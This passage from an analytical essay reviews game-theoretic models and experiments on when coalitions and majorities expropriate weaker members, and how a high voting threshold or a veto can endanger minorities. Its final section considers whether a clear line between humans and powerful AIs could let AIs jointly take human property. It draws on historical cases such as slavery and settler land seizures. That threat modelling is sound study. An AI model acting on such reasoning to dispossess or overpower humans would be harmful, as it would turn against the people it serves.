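These sizes depend on the agents not being exactly equal in power. Egorov and Sonin also describe a club in which each member has one vote and a strict majority can expel the rest. A pair is stable because neither member can expel the other. Any two members of a trio can therefore safely expel the third, even though a trio is stable when its members differ slightly in power. The stable sizes in this club are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

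### Why a higher threshold need not protect more people

Constitutions often require more than a simple majority for drastic decisions, and Usher says this helps protect minorities. In the 2008 model, however, raising the required majority, $\alpha$, can endanger people who were safe before. The table shows what happens to Agents 3, 4 and 5 at different thresholds.

| Share of power that a winning group must exceed | Who loses |
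|---|---|
| 50% | nobody |
| 56% | Agent 3 |
| 58% | Agent 5 |
| 60% | Agent 3 |
| 65% | Agent 4 |
| 70% | Agent 3 |
| 80% | nobody |

With a 60 percent threshold, Agents 4 and 5 can eliminate Agent 3 because together they have three quarters of the power. Agent 5 then has 56 percent of what remains, which isn't enough to eliminate Agent 4. Under a simple majority it would be enough, so Agent 4 would have refused to take part. The higher threshold removes that danger to Agent 4, so Agent 3 is no longer safe. All three are safe again only when the threshold reaches 75 percent, which is too high for any pair.

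### Stalin's colleagues and other evidence

The model's best-known illustration is the Soviet leadership around the time of Stalin's death. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin give Stalin a power of 20 and Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief, a power of 10. Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin have powers of 3, 4 and 5. While Stalin lived, the other four had a combined power of 22 out of 42 and could have removed him, but the three weakest would then have removed Beria. No one could safely help Stalin remove a colleague either, because Stalin would then have had more power than the rest combined. After Stalin died in March 1953, the three weakest could remove Beria without any of the three being removed next. Beria's colleagues had him arrested that June, and he was shot in December.

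This is very weak evidence, because nobody measured those powers and modest changes to them would change the model's prediction. If the agent with 5 had 8 instead, the five would still be stable during Stalin's lifetime, but after his death Beria would survive and the agent with 4 would lose. The model also predicts that the remaining trio would be stable, but it didn't last. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and by 1958 Khrushchev had taken it from Bulganin. The model could fit this if their powers shifted after 1953, but any outcome could be explained that way.

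Egorov and Sonin call the model "conceptual" and think it fits research on African governments, whose ruling coalitions are fairly large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion. But a leader who was buying off potential rebels would also bring many groups into government, so this hardly tests the idea that members hold back for fear of being eliminated next. They also cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Being the strongest member of a regime is clearly dangerous, but many theories of dictatorship would predict that. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin make a more distinctive prediction in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, an earlier version of the paper. They expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

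The most direct test is a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019), in which 132 students at the University of Hawaii played the game for money. Three players with powers of 20, 35 and 45 competed for a pot, usually of $5. They took turns proposing coalitions, and a proposal passed if those who accepted it had more than half the total power. According to the model, all three should share the pot every time.

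All three players shared what was at stake in about 30 percent of the early games and 40 percent of the later ones. More than half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything, which could happen only if a weaker player had first helped a stronger one exclude the third. At the start of a game, players with 20 accepted about two in five offers to form a pair.

Players who thought ahead could exploit those who did not. A player with 35 earned an average of $2.84 by proposing a pair with the weakest player, and $1.80 by proposing that all three share. Experience helped weak players, and the proportion of players whom Jandoc and Juarez classed as short-sighted fell from 29 to 19 percent. When the researchers raised the pot to $50 in the last game of some sessions, all three players shared it about 62 percent of the time, though this figure is rough because there were so few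 sessions. So members of a coalition can learn to hold back for the reasons in the model, but they may eliminate several members while they are learning.

### When the stronger side can lose

An earlier period of Soviet politics fits the 2008 model badly. In the mid-1920s Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. Stalin then turned on them with the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, whom he removed in 1929 and 1930. The perfectly far-sighted allies in the 2008 model would not have joined him. Stalin's actual allies may have misjudged him, as the students misjudged their partners, but Polborn and Polborn show that allies could behave this way without making a mistake.

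In their model, three agents still foresee everything and still can't make binding promises, but the stronger side doesn't always win a fight. If the attackers have a combined power of $a$ and the defenders $d$, the attackers win with probability

$$\frac{a^k}{a^k+d^k}$$

The exponent $k$ measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. The table gives the chance that a side with 60 percent of the power beats a side with 40 percent.

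| $k$ | Chance that the stronger side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 7 | 94% |

As $k$ grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as in the 2008 model. Whenever $k$ is above 1, two agents left alone will fight. If $k$ is 2, an agent with 60 percent of the power would get 60 percent of the prize in peace, but has a 69 percent chance of winning all of it by fighting. Anyone who joins a coalition of two therefore knows they will have to fight their partner afterwards.

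They may join anyway. Take powers of 9, 10 and 11, which are stable in the 2008 model, and let $k$ be 2. If Agents 9 and 10 attack Agent 11 and then fight each other, Agent 9's chance of ending up with everything is

$$\frac{19^2}{19^2+11^2}\times\frac{9^2}{9^2+10^2} = 0.749\times 0.448 \approx 0.335$$

In peace, Agent 9 would get 30 percent of the prize. If it joins Agent 10, the pair has a large advantage over Agent 11. Agent 9 will probably lose the fight with Agent 10, but its chances in that fight are close to even. Even at $k=7$, it would gain by joining. This result depends on the uncertainty of fights. If the stronger side always won, Agent 9 would be sure to lose to Agent 10 and would refuse to join.

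Peace also breaks down at $k=2$ in the standard example of 3, 4 and 5, but there the victim is Agent 3. Agents 4 and 5 together have a 90 percent chance of eliminating it. Agent 4 then has a 39 percent chance of beating Agent 5, so it expects 35 percent of the prize, more than the third it has in peace.

Making fights more predictable discourages such coalitions, but it doesn't bring back peace, because in Polborn and Polborn's model an agent can also start a fight alone. Suppose that $k$ is 4 and Agent 4 attacks Agent 5 alone. Agent 3 would have preferred peace, which gave it 25 percent of the prize, but that is no longer possible. If it stays out, it will have to fight the winner, who will probably be Agent 5, and its chance of winning the whole prize is about 15 percent. If it joins the attack, its chance is 19 percent. So Agent 3 joins, as Agent 4 foresaw, and Agent 4 has about a 60 percent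 chance of winning the whole prize.

In the 2008 model, Agent 3 could keep the peace by refusing to take part. That is realistic for a vote, since one legislator can't expel another without a majority, but much less realistic when the agents have weapons. The 2008 model is therefore the better guide for coalitions whose members follow the voting rules, and Polborn and Polborn's model is the better guide for open conflict.

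They find that peace among three agents is stable only at intermediate values of $k$, and even then only for a small set of power distributions. If anything, their test favours peace, because an agent deciding whether to attack assumes that the alternative is lasting peace rather than an attack by someone else. They prove that no other distribution becomes stable under any fixed order of moves that gives each agent at least one chance to start a conflict.

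It is uncertain how far this applies to real conflicts. Polborn and Polborn study only three agents, whose powers don't change when they win or lose soldiers. The formula may also be the wrong one. Hwang, who estimated several formulas of this kind from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, notes that researchers disagree about which is most plausible.

Polborn and Polborn also assume at first that fighting destroys nothing, and that an agent would rather have a 60 percent chance of the whole prize than a guaranteed 45 percent of it. Many people would prefer the guaranteed share. A cautious Agent 9 would keep its 30 percent instead of gambling on a 33.5 percent chance of everything.

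However, as Polborn and Polborn point out, the cost of fighting can also make a first attack more attractive. Take powers of 10, 13 and 20, with $k$ at 1.2, which are stable when fighting costs nothing. If every fight destroys 4 percent of the original prize, Agents 13 and 20 can gain by eliminating Agent 10, because it would no longer be worthwhile for either to attack the other afterwards. Agent 13's expected share rises from 30.2 to 30.5 percent of the original prize, and Agent 20's from 46.5 to 47.0 percent. (Polborn and Polborn's own example, with powers of 1, 4 and 5 and $k$ at 2.2, doesn't work. They describe it as stable when fighting is free, but by their formula Agent 5 would already gain by attacking Agent 4 while Agent 1 stayed out.)

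The gains are small, but they have the same source as the danger of a higher voting threshold. Agent 10 was safe only while its rivals had reason to fear each other, and a binding promise between them would remove that fear more completely than the cost of a war would.

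## How owners protect one another when votes are repeated

The victims of an ordinary majority vote lose their property but can still vote, unlike agents in the junta models, who lose their power along with their share of the spoils. These victims can endanger the people who helped expropriate them, because voters with nothing left to lose have little reason to oppose the next expropriation. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) models this danger. Its players vote repeatedly on how to divide a fixed amount of wealth, and the outcome of each vote becomes the starting point for the next.

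The model always includes at least one veto player, an agent who must consent to any change. This could be a president or a supreme court. An earlier version of the paper, *Endogenous Property Rights* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2013), points out that it could also be someone with the military or economic means to block a change.

### A deal that two poor owners refuse

In the simplest example, five players own ten units of wealth. Players 1 to 4 own 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and player 5 owns none, which is written (1, 2, 3, 4; 0). Player 5 has a veto and makes all the proposals. A proposal needs three votes, including player 5's, and players who would neither gain nor lose vote for it.

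If there were only one vote, player 5 would leave players 1 and 2 alone and take everything from players 3 and 4. The result would be (1, 2, 0, 0; 7), and players 1 and 2 would have no reason to object.

When there are more votes to come, players 1 and 2 do have a reason to vote against the first proposal, even if they care nothing for players 3 and 4. If it passed, players 3 and 4 would own nothing, so they would go along with a second proposal, (0, 0, 0, 0; 10), and with player 5 they would have the three votes needed to pass it. Players 1 and 2 would then have kept their property for only one period longer than the people they helped to rob. They foresee this, so they vote against the first proposal.

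But the original division doesn't last either. Player 5 can still propose changes that players 1 and 2 have no reason to fear, and Diermeier and colleagues find that the players end up with one of three divisions.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 (veto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| First possible outcome | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second possible outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
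| Third possible outcome | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In each outcome, three of the four players without a veto own equal amounts and the fourth owns nothing. Their equal holdings give each of the three a reason to defend the other two, because if player 5 took the property of one, player 5 could outvote the two remaining owners with the help of the two players who had nothing. In the restraint condition, $p$ is 1 for any of the three who helps take another's property.

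The three have to be equal because a poorer member would not defend the wealth the others hold above her own level. Suppose the division is (3, 3, 2, 0; 2). Player 3 loses nothing if player 5 cuts players 1 and 2 to two units each, and players 1, 2 and 3 will then be safe. The fourth player has nothing because a group of three is large enough. If four players each owned two units, any three of them could let player 5 rob the other one without endangering themselves.

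So the two poor owners' refusal protects the rich much less than it first seems to. It prevents player 5 from taking everything, but player 4, the richest at the start, still loses everything in two of the three outcomes. Player 1, who started with the least, gains in all three.

### Larger groups

The size of a protected group depends on how many votes it takes to block a change. If there are $n$ players and a change needs $k$ votes, then

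$$d = n-k+1$$

players can block it. Diermeier and colleagues prove that in any stable division, the players without a veto form as many groups of exactly $d$ as their number allows. Wealth is equal within a group but can differ between groups. Anyone left over has nothing. For 100 players, one of whom has a veto, the formula gives the following.

| Votes needed | Size of each group | Number of groups | Players left over with nothing |
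|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 67 | 34 | 2 | 31 |
| 75 | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| 90 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

No real democracy looks like the first row, where 49 of every 100 people own nothing and another 50 own identical amounts, so the model, taken literally, doesn't explain why majorities usually leave minorities' property alone. It does show that self-interested owners can protect one another without a constitution, even when none of them is strong enough to protect itself.

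Richer players can also have a reason to protect poorer ones. Suppose a change needs four of five votes, so two players can block it, and the division is (4, 4, 2, 2; 0). If player 3 loses a unit to the veto player, player 4 no longer has an equal partner. Player 4 might then fall to player 3's level. The division could also become (4, 1, 1, 4; 2), in which player 4 replaces player 2 as player 1's partner and player 2 drops from four units to one. If player 2 expects that, she has a reason to defend player 3's second unit. The poor don't have the same reason to defend the rich. If player 2 loses one unit, player 1 will lose something next, but players 3 and 4 need not lose anything.

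This kind of protection does not extend to wealth that one owner gains alone. If one member of the trio in (3, 3, 3, 0; 1) works hard and produces a fourth unit, the others have no reason to defend it, and player 5 can take it with their votes. Owners who want to get richer have to do so together. The 2013 version mentions this need to coordinate investment. The need to coordinate would weaken the incentive to produce even in a society where nobody feared losing everything.

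The protection also depends on how finely people can divide wealth and how patient they are. Diermeier and colleagues assume that wealth comes in indivisible units and that players would always wait a period to have one more unit. With ten units, this requires a unit next period to be worth more than eleven twelfths of a unit today. If votes are a year apart and people discount the future at 5 percent a year, the assumption holds only if the society's wealth is divided into at most 18 units. With monthly votes, the limit rises to 244.

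If wealth can be divided into units that are too small relative to the players' patience, the veto player can make each loss so small that an owner prefers a quick gain to protecting the others. Salvatore Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021) analyses the extreme case, in which wealth is perfectly divisible. The veto player eventually gets almost everything, however patient the others are, though patience slows the process. Anastassios Kalandrakis (2004) found that in a game with three players and no veto, eventually whoever makes the proposal takes everything that round. Repeated voting therefore doesn't guarantee that owners will protect one another.

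### Guarantees that put other people in danger

Suppose the players have reached (3, 3, 3, 0; 1), and a constitutional reform gives player 1 a veto as well. Player 1 had been defending players 2 and 3 only because he would have been expropriated next. His veto removes that reason to defend them, even though it looks like an extra safeguard against player 5.

Players 1 and 5 can now rob players 2 and 3 with the vote of player 4, who has nothing to lose. They may take everything and share it between themselves. Or they may stop when players 2, 3 and 4 have one unit each, player 1 has four and player 5 has three. The three poorer players can then protect one another, but players 2 and 3 have lost four of the six units they had between them.

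A higher voting threshold can have a similar effect. If a change needs four votes instead of three, two equal owners are enough to block it. Players 1 and 2 no longer need player 3, so they can safely join players 4 and 5 in voting to give player 3's property to player 5. The result could be (3, 3, 0, 0; 4), or (4, 4, 0, 0; 2) if player 5 shares some of the gains with players 1 and 2.

Diermeier and colleagues show that these cases aren't unusual. Under any rule short of unanimity, giving a veto to someone who owns anything always upsets a stable division. Raising the threshold by one vote, but not to unanimity, upsets it whenever every group has a different amount of wealth. Some divisions survive a higher threshold. If six players have one unit each and a seventh has a veto but no wealth, the division is stable whether a change needs five votes or six, because the six owners can regroup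 from two trios into three pairs. Unanimity protects everyone because it gives everyone a veto.

As in the 2008 model, a stronger safeguard can remove an accomplice's fear of being next. A government could exploit this by irrevocably exempting some owners before trying to expropriate the rest.

The result is compatible with a well-known argument that vetoes protect property. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown a more trustworthy borrower by giving Parliament power over it. The government paid 14 percent interest on a loan in 1693 and about 3 percent in the 1730s. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) doubt that Parliament deserves most of the credit, because interest rates stayed high for decades and rose and fell with wars. But even if North and Weingast are right, the people with the veto were protecting their own money,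 since many of the government's creditors sat in Parliament or had friends there. Diermeier and colleagues agree that a veto protects whoever holds it, and their warning concerns people who don't hold one.

### Majorities that change

So far one player has always had a veto. When nobody has a veto, the losers can try to break up the majority by offering some of its members more, as in Usher's example of five people. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks this instability protects people, although it seemed to do little for minorities.

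Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, compared two traditions that disagree about what makes democracy stable. Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, worried about cycles, in which one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. Pluralists thought democracy was safest when people had many interests and formed different alliances on different questions. Miller noticed that the preferences pluralists considered healthy were essentially the ones that produce cycles.

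Majority preferences can form a cycle when just three people divide 100 units. Two of them prefer (0, 60, 40) to (60, 40, 0), two prefer (40, 0, 60) to (0, 60, 40), and two prefer (60, 40, 0) to (40, 0, 60). Each person is on the losing side once. Miller (1992) proves in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* that whenever majority preferences contain a cycle, nobody is on the losing side of every choice. People who lose a vote but expect to win a later one have less reason to take up arms. Expecting to lose later also gives the winners some reason to limit what a majority may do.

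McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues from the same instability that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it gives people the best chance of overturning a bad outcome. Suppose eight voters form two blocs of three and one bloc of two. If five votes are enough, any two blocs can win together, so the small bloc is as useful a partner as the others. If the threshold is six, the two larger blocs are the only pair that can win. They can exclude the small bloc every time, and it can't tempt either of them away. If the threshold is seven, all three blocs have to agree.

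Higher voting thresholds also make it harder to return property after a majority has taken it. If returning it requires 67 of 100 votes, 34 beneficiaries can block the return, compared with 50 if it requires only 51 votes.

McGann's argument depends on people not knowing what the starting position will be. People who already own property, and want only to keep it, are safest when every change needs unanimous consent. They would prefer majority rule only if they thought they might already have lost their property by the time the rule began to matter. A new majority can return land or money, but it can't return what the old one has spent or destroyed.

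Shifting majorities also require voters who are willing to change sides. Miller describes a society with two blocs of unequal size that disagree on everything. The smaller bloc loses every vote, and it can't change that by making better offers if nobody in the larger bloc will accept one.

Northern Ireland came close to this between 1921 and 1972. Unionists, nearly all of them Protestants, won every election to the regional parliament. Catholics complained of unfair treatment in public housing, council jobs and the drawing of electoral boundaries, and an official inquiry in 1969 found many of the complaints justified. The majority did not confiscate Catholics' farms or homes, but we can't tell whether it would have done so if it had been free to. The British act that created the parliament forbade it to take property without compensation, and the larger British electorate backed that ban.

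### Including everyone

Politicians often share benefits far more widely than they need to in order to win a vote. Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, offered a self-interested explanation for this habit in the US Congress. Suppose each of $N$ legislators wants a project that brings benefits $b$ to the legislator's own district and costs $c$, which is less than $b$. All the districts share the costs equally. The smallest possible majority contains a fraction

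$$a=\frac{N+1}{2N}$$

of the legislators. If it approves only its own members' projects, every district pays $ac$, but only the winners' districts receive $b$. A legislator who is equally likely to be in any such majority expects

$$a(b-ac)+(1-a)(-ac)=a(b-c)$$

If they approve everyone's project, each district gets $b-c$ for certain. That is more, because $a$ is less than 1.

Suppose five legislators each have a project that brings their own district benefits of 10 and costs 6, shared equally among all five districts. If a majority of three funds only its own projects, its districts gain 6.4 each and the other two lose 3.6 each. A legislator who doesn't know which side they will be on can expect 2.4, compared with a certain 4 if all five projects go ahead. In the House of Representatives, which has 435 members, a bare majority is just over half the members, so including everyone almost doubles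 what each member can expect.

The explanation works only while legislators are uncertain. Once the three winners know who they are, each prefers 6.4 to 4. Even before that, a legislator who was confident enough of winning would prefer to leave the two losers out. If $\pi$ is the legislator's own chance of being in the majority, including everyone is better only when

$$\pi < 1-\frac{(1-a)c}{b}$$

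With these numbers, the limit is 76 percent. Someone with a 60 percent chance of winning would vote to include everyone, but a member of a permanent majority would not.

The comparison also depends on the projects being worth more than they cost, and a taking that only moves money creates no such surplus. Leaving everyone's property alone is the equivalent, for expropriation, of including everyone. As in Buchanan and Tullock's three-way division, uncertainty about who will win gives people a reason to prefer this only if takings are wasteful or people dislike risk.

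The evidence for universal coalitions is mixed. Weingast wanted to explain why majorities in Congress were often much larger than necessary. But Robert Stein and Kenneth Bickers, in *Universalism and the Electoral Connection* (1994), found that most of the individual federal programmes they examined benefited only a minority of districts. Legislators may include everyone by giving different districts different programmes, which is harder to test. Districts that are included may still be treated unequally. *Universalism and the Value of Political Power* estimates that about 17 percent of a 1992 capital budget for bridges would have gone elsewhere if need alone had determined the allocation.

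### People who expect to become rich

A voter may also oppose taking from the rich because she hopes to be rich herself. The economist Arthur Okun recalled that when Senator George McGovern proposed confiscatory taxes on large inheritances in 1972, blue-collar workers protested. Okun thought they wanted it to remain possible to become very rich. Many economists found this plausible only if the workers overestimated their chances, since the members of a majority can't all expect to overtake one another.

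*Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (Benabou and Ok, 2001) shows that a majority can correctly expect to be richer than average in the future, even without overtaking most people. This can happen when each extra dollar of present income adds less to future income than the one before. The rich then fall back more than people in the middle do, which lowers the average that people in the middle have to beat.

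Suppose three people earn $9,000, $49,000 and $100,000, and each person's income in the next period is eight times the square root of their present income, with both measured in thousands of dollars.

| | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $9,000 | $49,000 | $100,000 | $52,700 |
| Next period | $24,000 | $56,000 | $80,000 | $53,300 |
| The period after | $39,200 | $59,900 | $71,600 | $56,900 |

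The middle earner has more reason to oppose income sharing the longer it will last, because her income is below average now and above average later. If the three vote on sharing this period's income equally, she would gain about $3,700, so she votes yes. If they vote now on sharing next period's income, she would lose about $2,700, so she joins the richest person in voting no. A rule that covered the first two periods would still leave her about $1,000 ahead, but one that covered all three would leave her about $2,000 behind.

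In Benabou and Ok's own example, luck also affects income, and the distribution of income stays the same from one period to the next. Three quarters of the population earn less than average, yet two thirds can correctly expect an above-average income in the next period. A few people get very lucky, which keeps the average above what most people earn.

Their argument works only if people are not very averse to risk, because redistribution also insures them against becoming poor. In data on American families, Benabou and Ok found that it took a horizon of about twenty years for most people to have an above-average expected income. At standard levels of risk aversion, the value of the insurance probably outweighed what the middle class could expect to gain from low taxes. Checchi and Filippin (2003) varied people's prospects of moving up in a laboratory test and found support for the hypothesis,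 after partly controlling for attitudes to risk and inequality. The effect therefore seems real, but probably too weak to explain much of American voters' restraint.

The hope of becoming rich also explains opposition to lasting taxes better than opposition to a single taking. Someone who expects to be rich in twenty years loses nothing if the majority seizes today's fortunes and then stops. She has a reason to object only if she expects one seizure to lead to others, so the argument still needs a precedent effect. The same hope may lead a poor voter to protect mine owners, but it gives her no reason to protect an ethnic group she could never join.

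### When a ruler needs one group's consent

In many expropriations, a ruler robs one group while another looks on. Weingast studied this situation in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, the ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to survive, and can buy that support with part of what he takes from the other. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

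Suppose that two groups have 8 units each and that a group loses 1 by resisting the ruler. The ruler tries to take 4 units from one group and give 1 to the other. If both groups resist, the attempt fails and each has 7. That is better for the victims, who would otherwise have 4, but the other group would have 9 if it didn't resist, so in a single round it has no selfish reason to help.

Repetition can give a group a reason to help the victim. Suppose the ruler would pick a victim at random each round, but one successful act of resistance would stop him for good. A group that accepted the bribe would average 6.5 per round in future, compared with 8 if the takings stopped. By helping, the group loses 2 now and gains 1.5 in every later round. That is worthwhile if the group gives each round at least 57 percent of the weight of the one before.

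If the ruler always robbed the same group, the other group would get 9 in every round and would never help the victim, however patient it was. If it valued each round at 90 percent of the one before, it would help only if it expected to be the victim at least a quarter of the time. Like the promise to include everyone, the alliance fails when people are sure which side they will be on.

Weingast's historical example is England in the 1680s. Charles II and then James II rewrote the charters of many towns to weaken the Whigs, who had tried to keep James from the throne, and most Tories went along with it. James then turned on the Tories too. In 1688 leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and the following year Parliament listed things that no king might do. Weingast argues that the list mattered because both parties now knew when to resist. Each had more reason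 to expect that the other would join in, although resistance itself was no easier.

### What people do in the laboratory

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui ran Weingast's game as an experiment in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007). One participant played the leader and could take money from two others, who then decided whether to pay to resist. As in the theory, resistance worked only if both took part. The game was one-shot, so a selfish player who had received a share of the money taken had no reason to help the victim.

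When the two couldn't communicate, leaders left both of them alone only 7 percent of the time. When the two could tell each other whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they exchanged messages before or after the leader's decision. The messages weren't binding, and under the standard theory, which assumes that players are selfish, they should have made no difference.

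Communication helped a great deal, but leaders still took from somebody at least 63 percent of the time. It could also backfire, because leaders who could see the messages used them to choose whom to take from. This version was one-shot, so fear of being next can't explain why anyone helped, and the results are better evidence about fellow feeling than about fear. The helpers presumably disliked the unfairness or believed that the other person was counting on them.

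Experiments with repeated votes come closer to the model that opened this section. In *The dynamics of distributive politics*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2011) had committees of three divide money under majority rule. In each round, the committee chose between the existing division and a randomly selected proposal, and the winner became the existing division for the next round. Battaglini and Palfrey varied how much weight the future carried and whether some division could beat every other in a direct vote.

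They found that people mostly voted selfishly and short-sightedly, supporting whichever division paid them more that round. This weakens the case for protection that depends on players 1 and 2 thinking a step ahead. But existing divisions tended to last, and the participants' choices suggested that they disliked risk. A person who dislikes risk would rather have a steady third of the money than a large share in some rounds and nothing in others, so an equal division can survive even if nobody thinks about precedents.

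Nunnari also tested his prediction about the veto player in the laboratory, and the results broadly supported it. The veto player's advantage grew over successive votes, as expected when wealth is easy to divide and the other players fail to stay united.

The outcome of repeated votes also depends on whether people can communicate and who can hear them. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari's *Durable Coalitions and Communication* (2017) compared committees that couldn't communicate, committees whose messages every member saw, and committees whose members could send private messages. Coalitions formed more often and lasted longer with either kind of communication. Committees with public messages more often gave everyone a share, while in those with private messages a majority more often divided the money among themselves and left the remaining member with nothing.

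## Whether the line between humans and AIs would stop further takings

Voters in those models protect one another because any of them could be the next to lose. If the victims differ from everyone else in some obvious way, the others may feel safe and allow the taking. Grace thinks such a dividing line could be the main danger to weak owners in a world with many powerful AIs, because it weakens deterrence in two ways.

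An obvious line between two groups makes a taking easier to organise. Anyone who wants to rob a minority normally has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach may report them to people who would punish the plot. If an organiser needs 51 recruits and each has a 2 percent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that all 51 keep quiet is only about 36 percent. But if everyone already expects one side of the line to stand together, nobody needs to recruit in secret. Others may even punish people who side with the victims.

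The line between humans and AIs can also look like a boundary where everyone expects takings to stop. The first taking is then safer for everyone inside the boundary, as in the earlier example where a sharp mark limited an onlooker's fear to one in ten. But Grace says the first taking looks like a special case only if no other line is as clear. Differences among AIs therefore matter, as well as differences between AIs and humans.

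### Marks that losers cannot shed

A line is most useful to takers if the losers can't cross it. Fearon (1999), in *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together*, uses this to explain why people competing for public jobs, contracts and money so often form ethnic coalitions. In his example, people vote for a social category, and the members of the winning category share $10 million. With 100 voters, members of a category that includes everybody get $100,000 each, while members of a category of 51 get about $196,000 each. If the winning category is a political party, the losers can join it, and the share falls towards $100,000. Categories based on descent keep the losers out, because people can't change who their parents were.

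Takers may also replace a mark that is too easy to shed. Fearon borrows an example from the political scientist Donald Horowitz. English colonists in seventeenth-century North America at first distinguished themselves as Christians from enslaved African "heathens". Some slaves became Christians, and after about 1680 the colonists spoke of "whites" and "blacks" instead. Virginia's assembly had already declared in 1667 that baptism did not free a slave.

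Caselli and Coleman (2013), in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*, work out how hard it must be to switch groups before the stronger group gains by taking a shared resource for itself. Suppose everyone earns 100 from their own work, and a common resource, such as a mine, brings in another 50 per head. If they share it equally, each person has 150. The stronger group, with 60 percent of the population, could keep the resource for itself, but this would waste 5 percent of everyone's income. Members of the weaker group would then pass themselves off as members of the stronger one until a share of the resource was no longer worth the trouble.

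| Cost of passing | Size of the stronger group afterwards | Income of an original member |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 142.5 |
| 60 | 83% | 152 |
| 80 | 63% | 171 |
| Passing is impossible | 60% | 174 |

The original winners gain more by taking than by sharing only if passing as one of them costs a loser more than about 58. Below that, too many losers join them.

Greater wealth can also protect the weaker group if its members can pass into the stronger one. If passing costs 60 and the mine brings in 100 per head instead of 50, everyone in the weaker group would pass, so the stronger group leaves the mine alone. When passing is impossible, a richer mine is only more attractive to take. Humans who can't pass as AIs would therefore get no such protection from their wealth.

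In Caselli and Coleman's model, a very small minority is safe because its share of the resource is worth less than what a conflict would waste. If conflict wastes 5 percent of the resource, a minority is safe when the stronger group has more than 95 percent of the population. But the model assumes that everyone gets an equal share in peacetime. Humans could be a tiny fraction of all agents and still own far more per head than most AIs.

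Caselli and Coleman admit that nobody has systematically measured how easily members of one group can pass as members of another. They argue that lasting discrimination against Irish and Italian immigrants to the United States was too hard to enforce because their descendants could soon have passed as members of the Anglo majority. Most black Americans could not pass. The argument is plausible, though slavery and the laws that followed it could explain much of the difference in how these groups were treated.

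### Theft across a line, security within it

Roko Mijic, who writes about AI risk, argued on the forum LessWrong that a society of competing AIs would keep property rights, because theft destroys more than it transfers. He granted that such a society might exclude humans from those rights, but thought it would be hard to reach that point step by step from present law. Another user objected that groups often agree to rob outsiders while respecting property among themselves. The user's main example was American slavery, which lasted until the 1860s in a country that otherwise had secure property and a strong rule of law. Because the racial line was clear to everyone, white Americans could profit from the theft without turning on one another, and the user thought the line between AIs and humans was just as clear.

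The reply was that alliances rarely follow such lines. White Germans fought white Englishmen, and each side sought allies among peoples much less like themselves. American history partly supports this. In the Civil War, white Americans fought each other, and about 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army. But by then hereditary slavery had lasted about two hundred years, so an alliance across the line came too late for most of its victims.

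In a private note that editors usually date to 1854, Abraham Lincoln argued that the lines used to justify slavery protected nobody. If lighter skin gave one man the right to enslave another, the first person he met with fairer skin could enslave him. If the right came from superior intellect, so could the first person he met who was cleverer. The logic is sound, but few white Southerners had reason to worry, because the law divided people into two colours instead of ranking them by shade. Many Northern voters came to fear the slaveholders, mainly because of their political power and the competition from slave labour.

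Assadi discusses two cases in which settlers took nearly everything from the people already living there. The first is the removal of the Cherokees from the south-eastern United States in the 1830s. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, and give up the rest of their land. Many Cherokees did become farmers, but Andrew Jackson's government expelled them anyway. Assadi thinks the expulsion was not only unjust but also irrational, because it gave Native nations further west less reason to trust American treaties and made the wars against them more costly.

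Historians see a less sharp contrast between the two presidents. Jefferson's government promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Native American land claims in the state, and in 1803 he privately recommended letting influential Native Americans run up debts so that they would give up land to pay them. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) emphasises how cotton planters who wanted the land, and the northern investors who financed them, could profit from removal. Removal could therefore be rational for the people who pushed for it even if it was bad for the country. About 1,500 American soldiers died in the Second Seminole War, which followed from the same policy.

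The clear line between settlers and Native Americans didn't unite white politicians. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. But taking Native American land did little to make white owners insecure. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, while the losses spread to other Native American nations. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

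Assadi's other case is Tasmania, which he considers the most plausible example of a total expropriation that made sense for the takers. He stresses the enormous technological gap between the British and the Aboriginal Tasmanians, and says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to conduct it. Henry Reynolds disagrees in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), arguing that the survivors stopped fighting in 1831 under a negotiated agreement, which the colonial government then broke. The colonists also suffered losses, with more than 200 killed according to Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014). Yet their own property remained secure, and in 1835 some of them crossed to the mainland and began taking Aboriginal land around what is now Melbourne.

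These cases are discouraging for humans. The takings spread, but mostly to other people on the wrong side of the same line.

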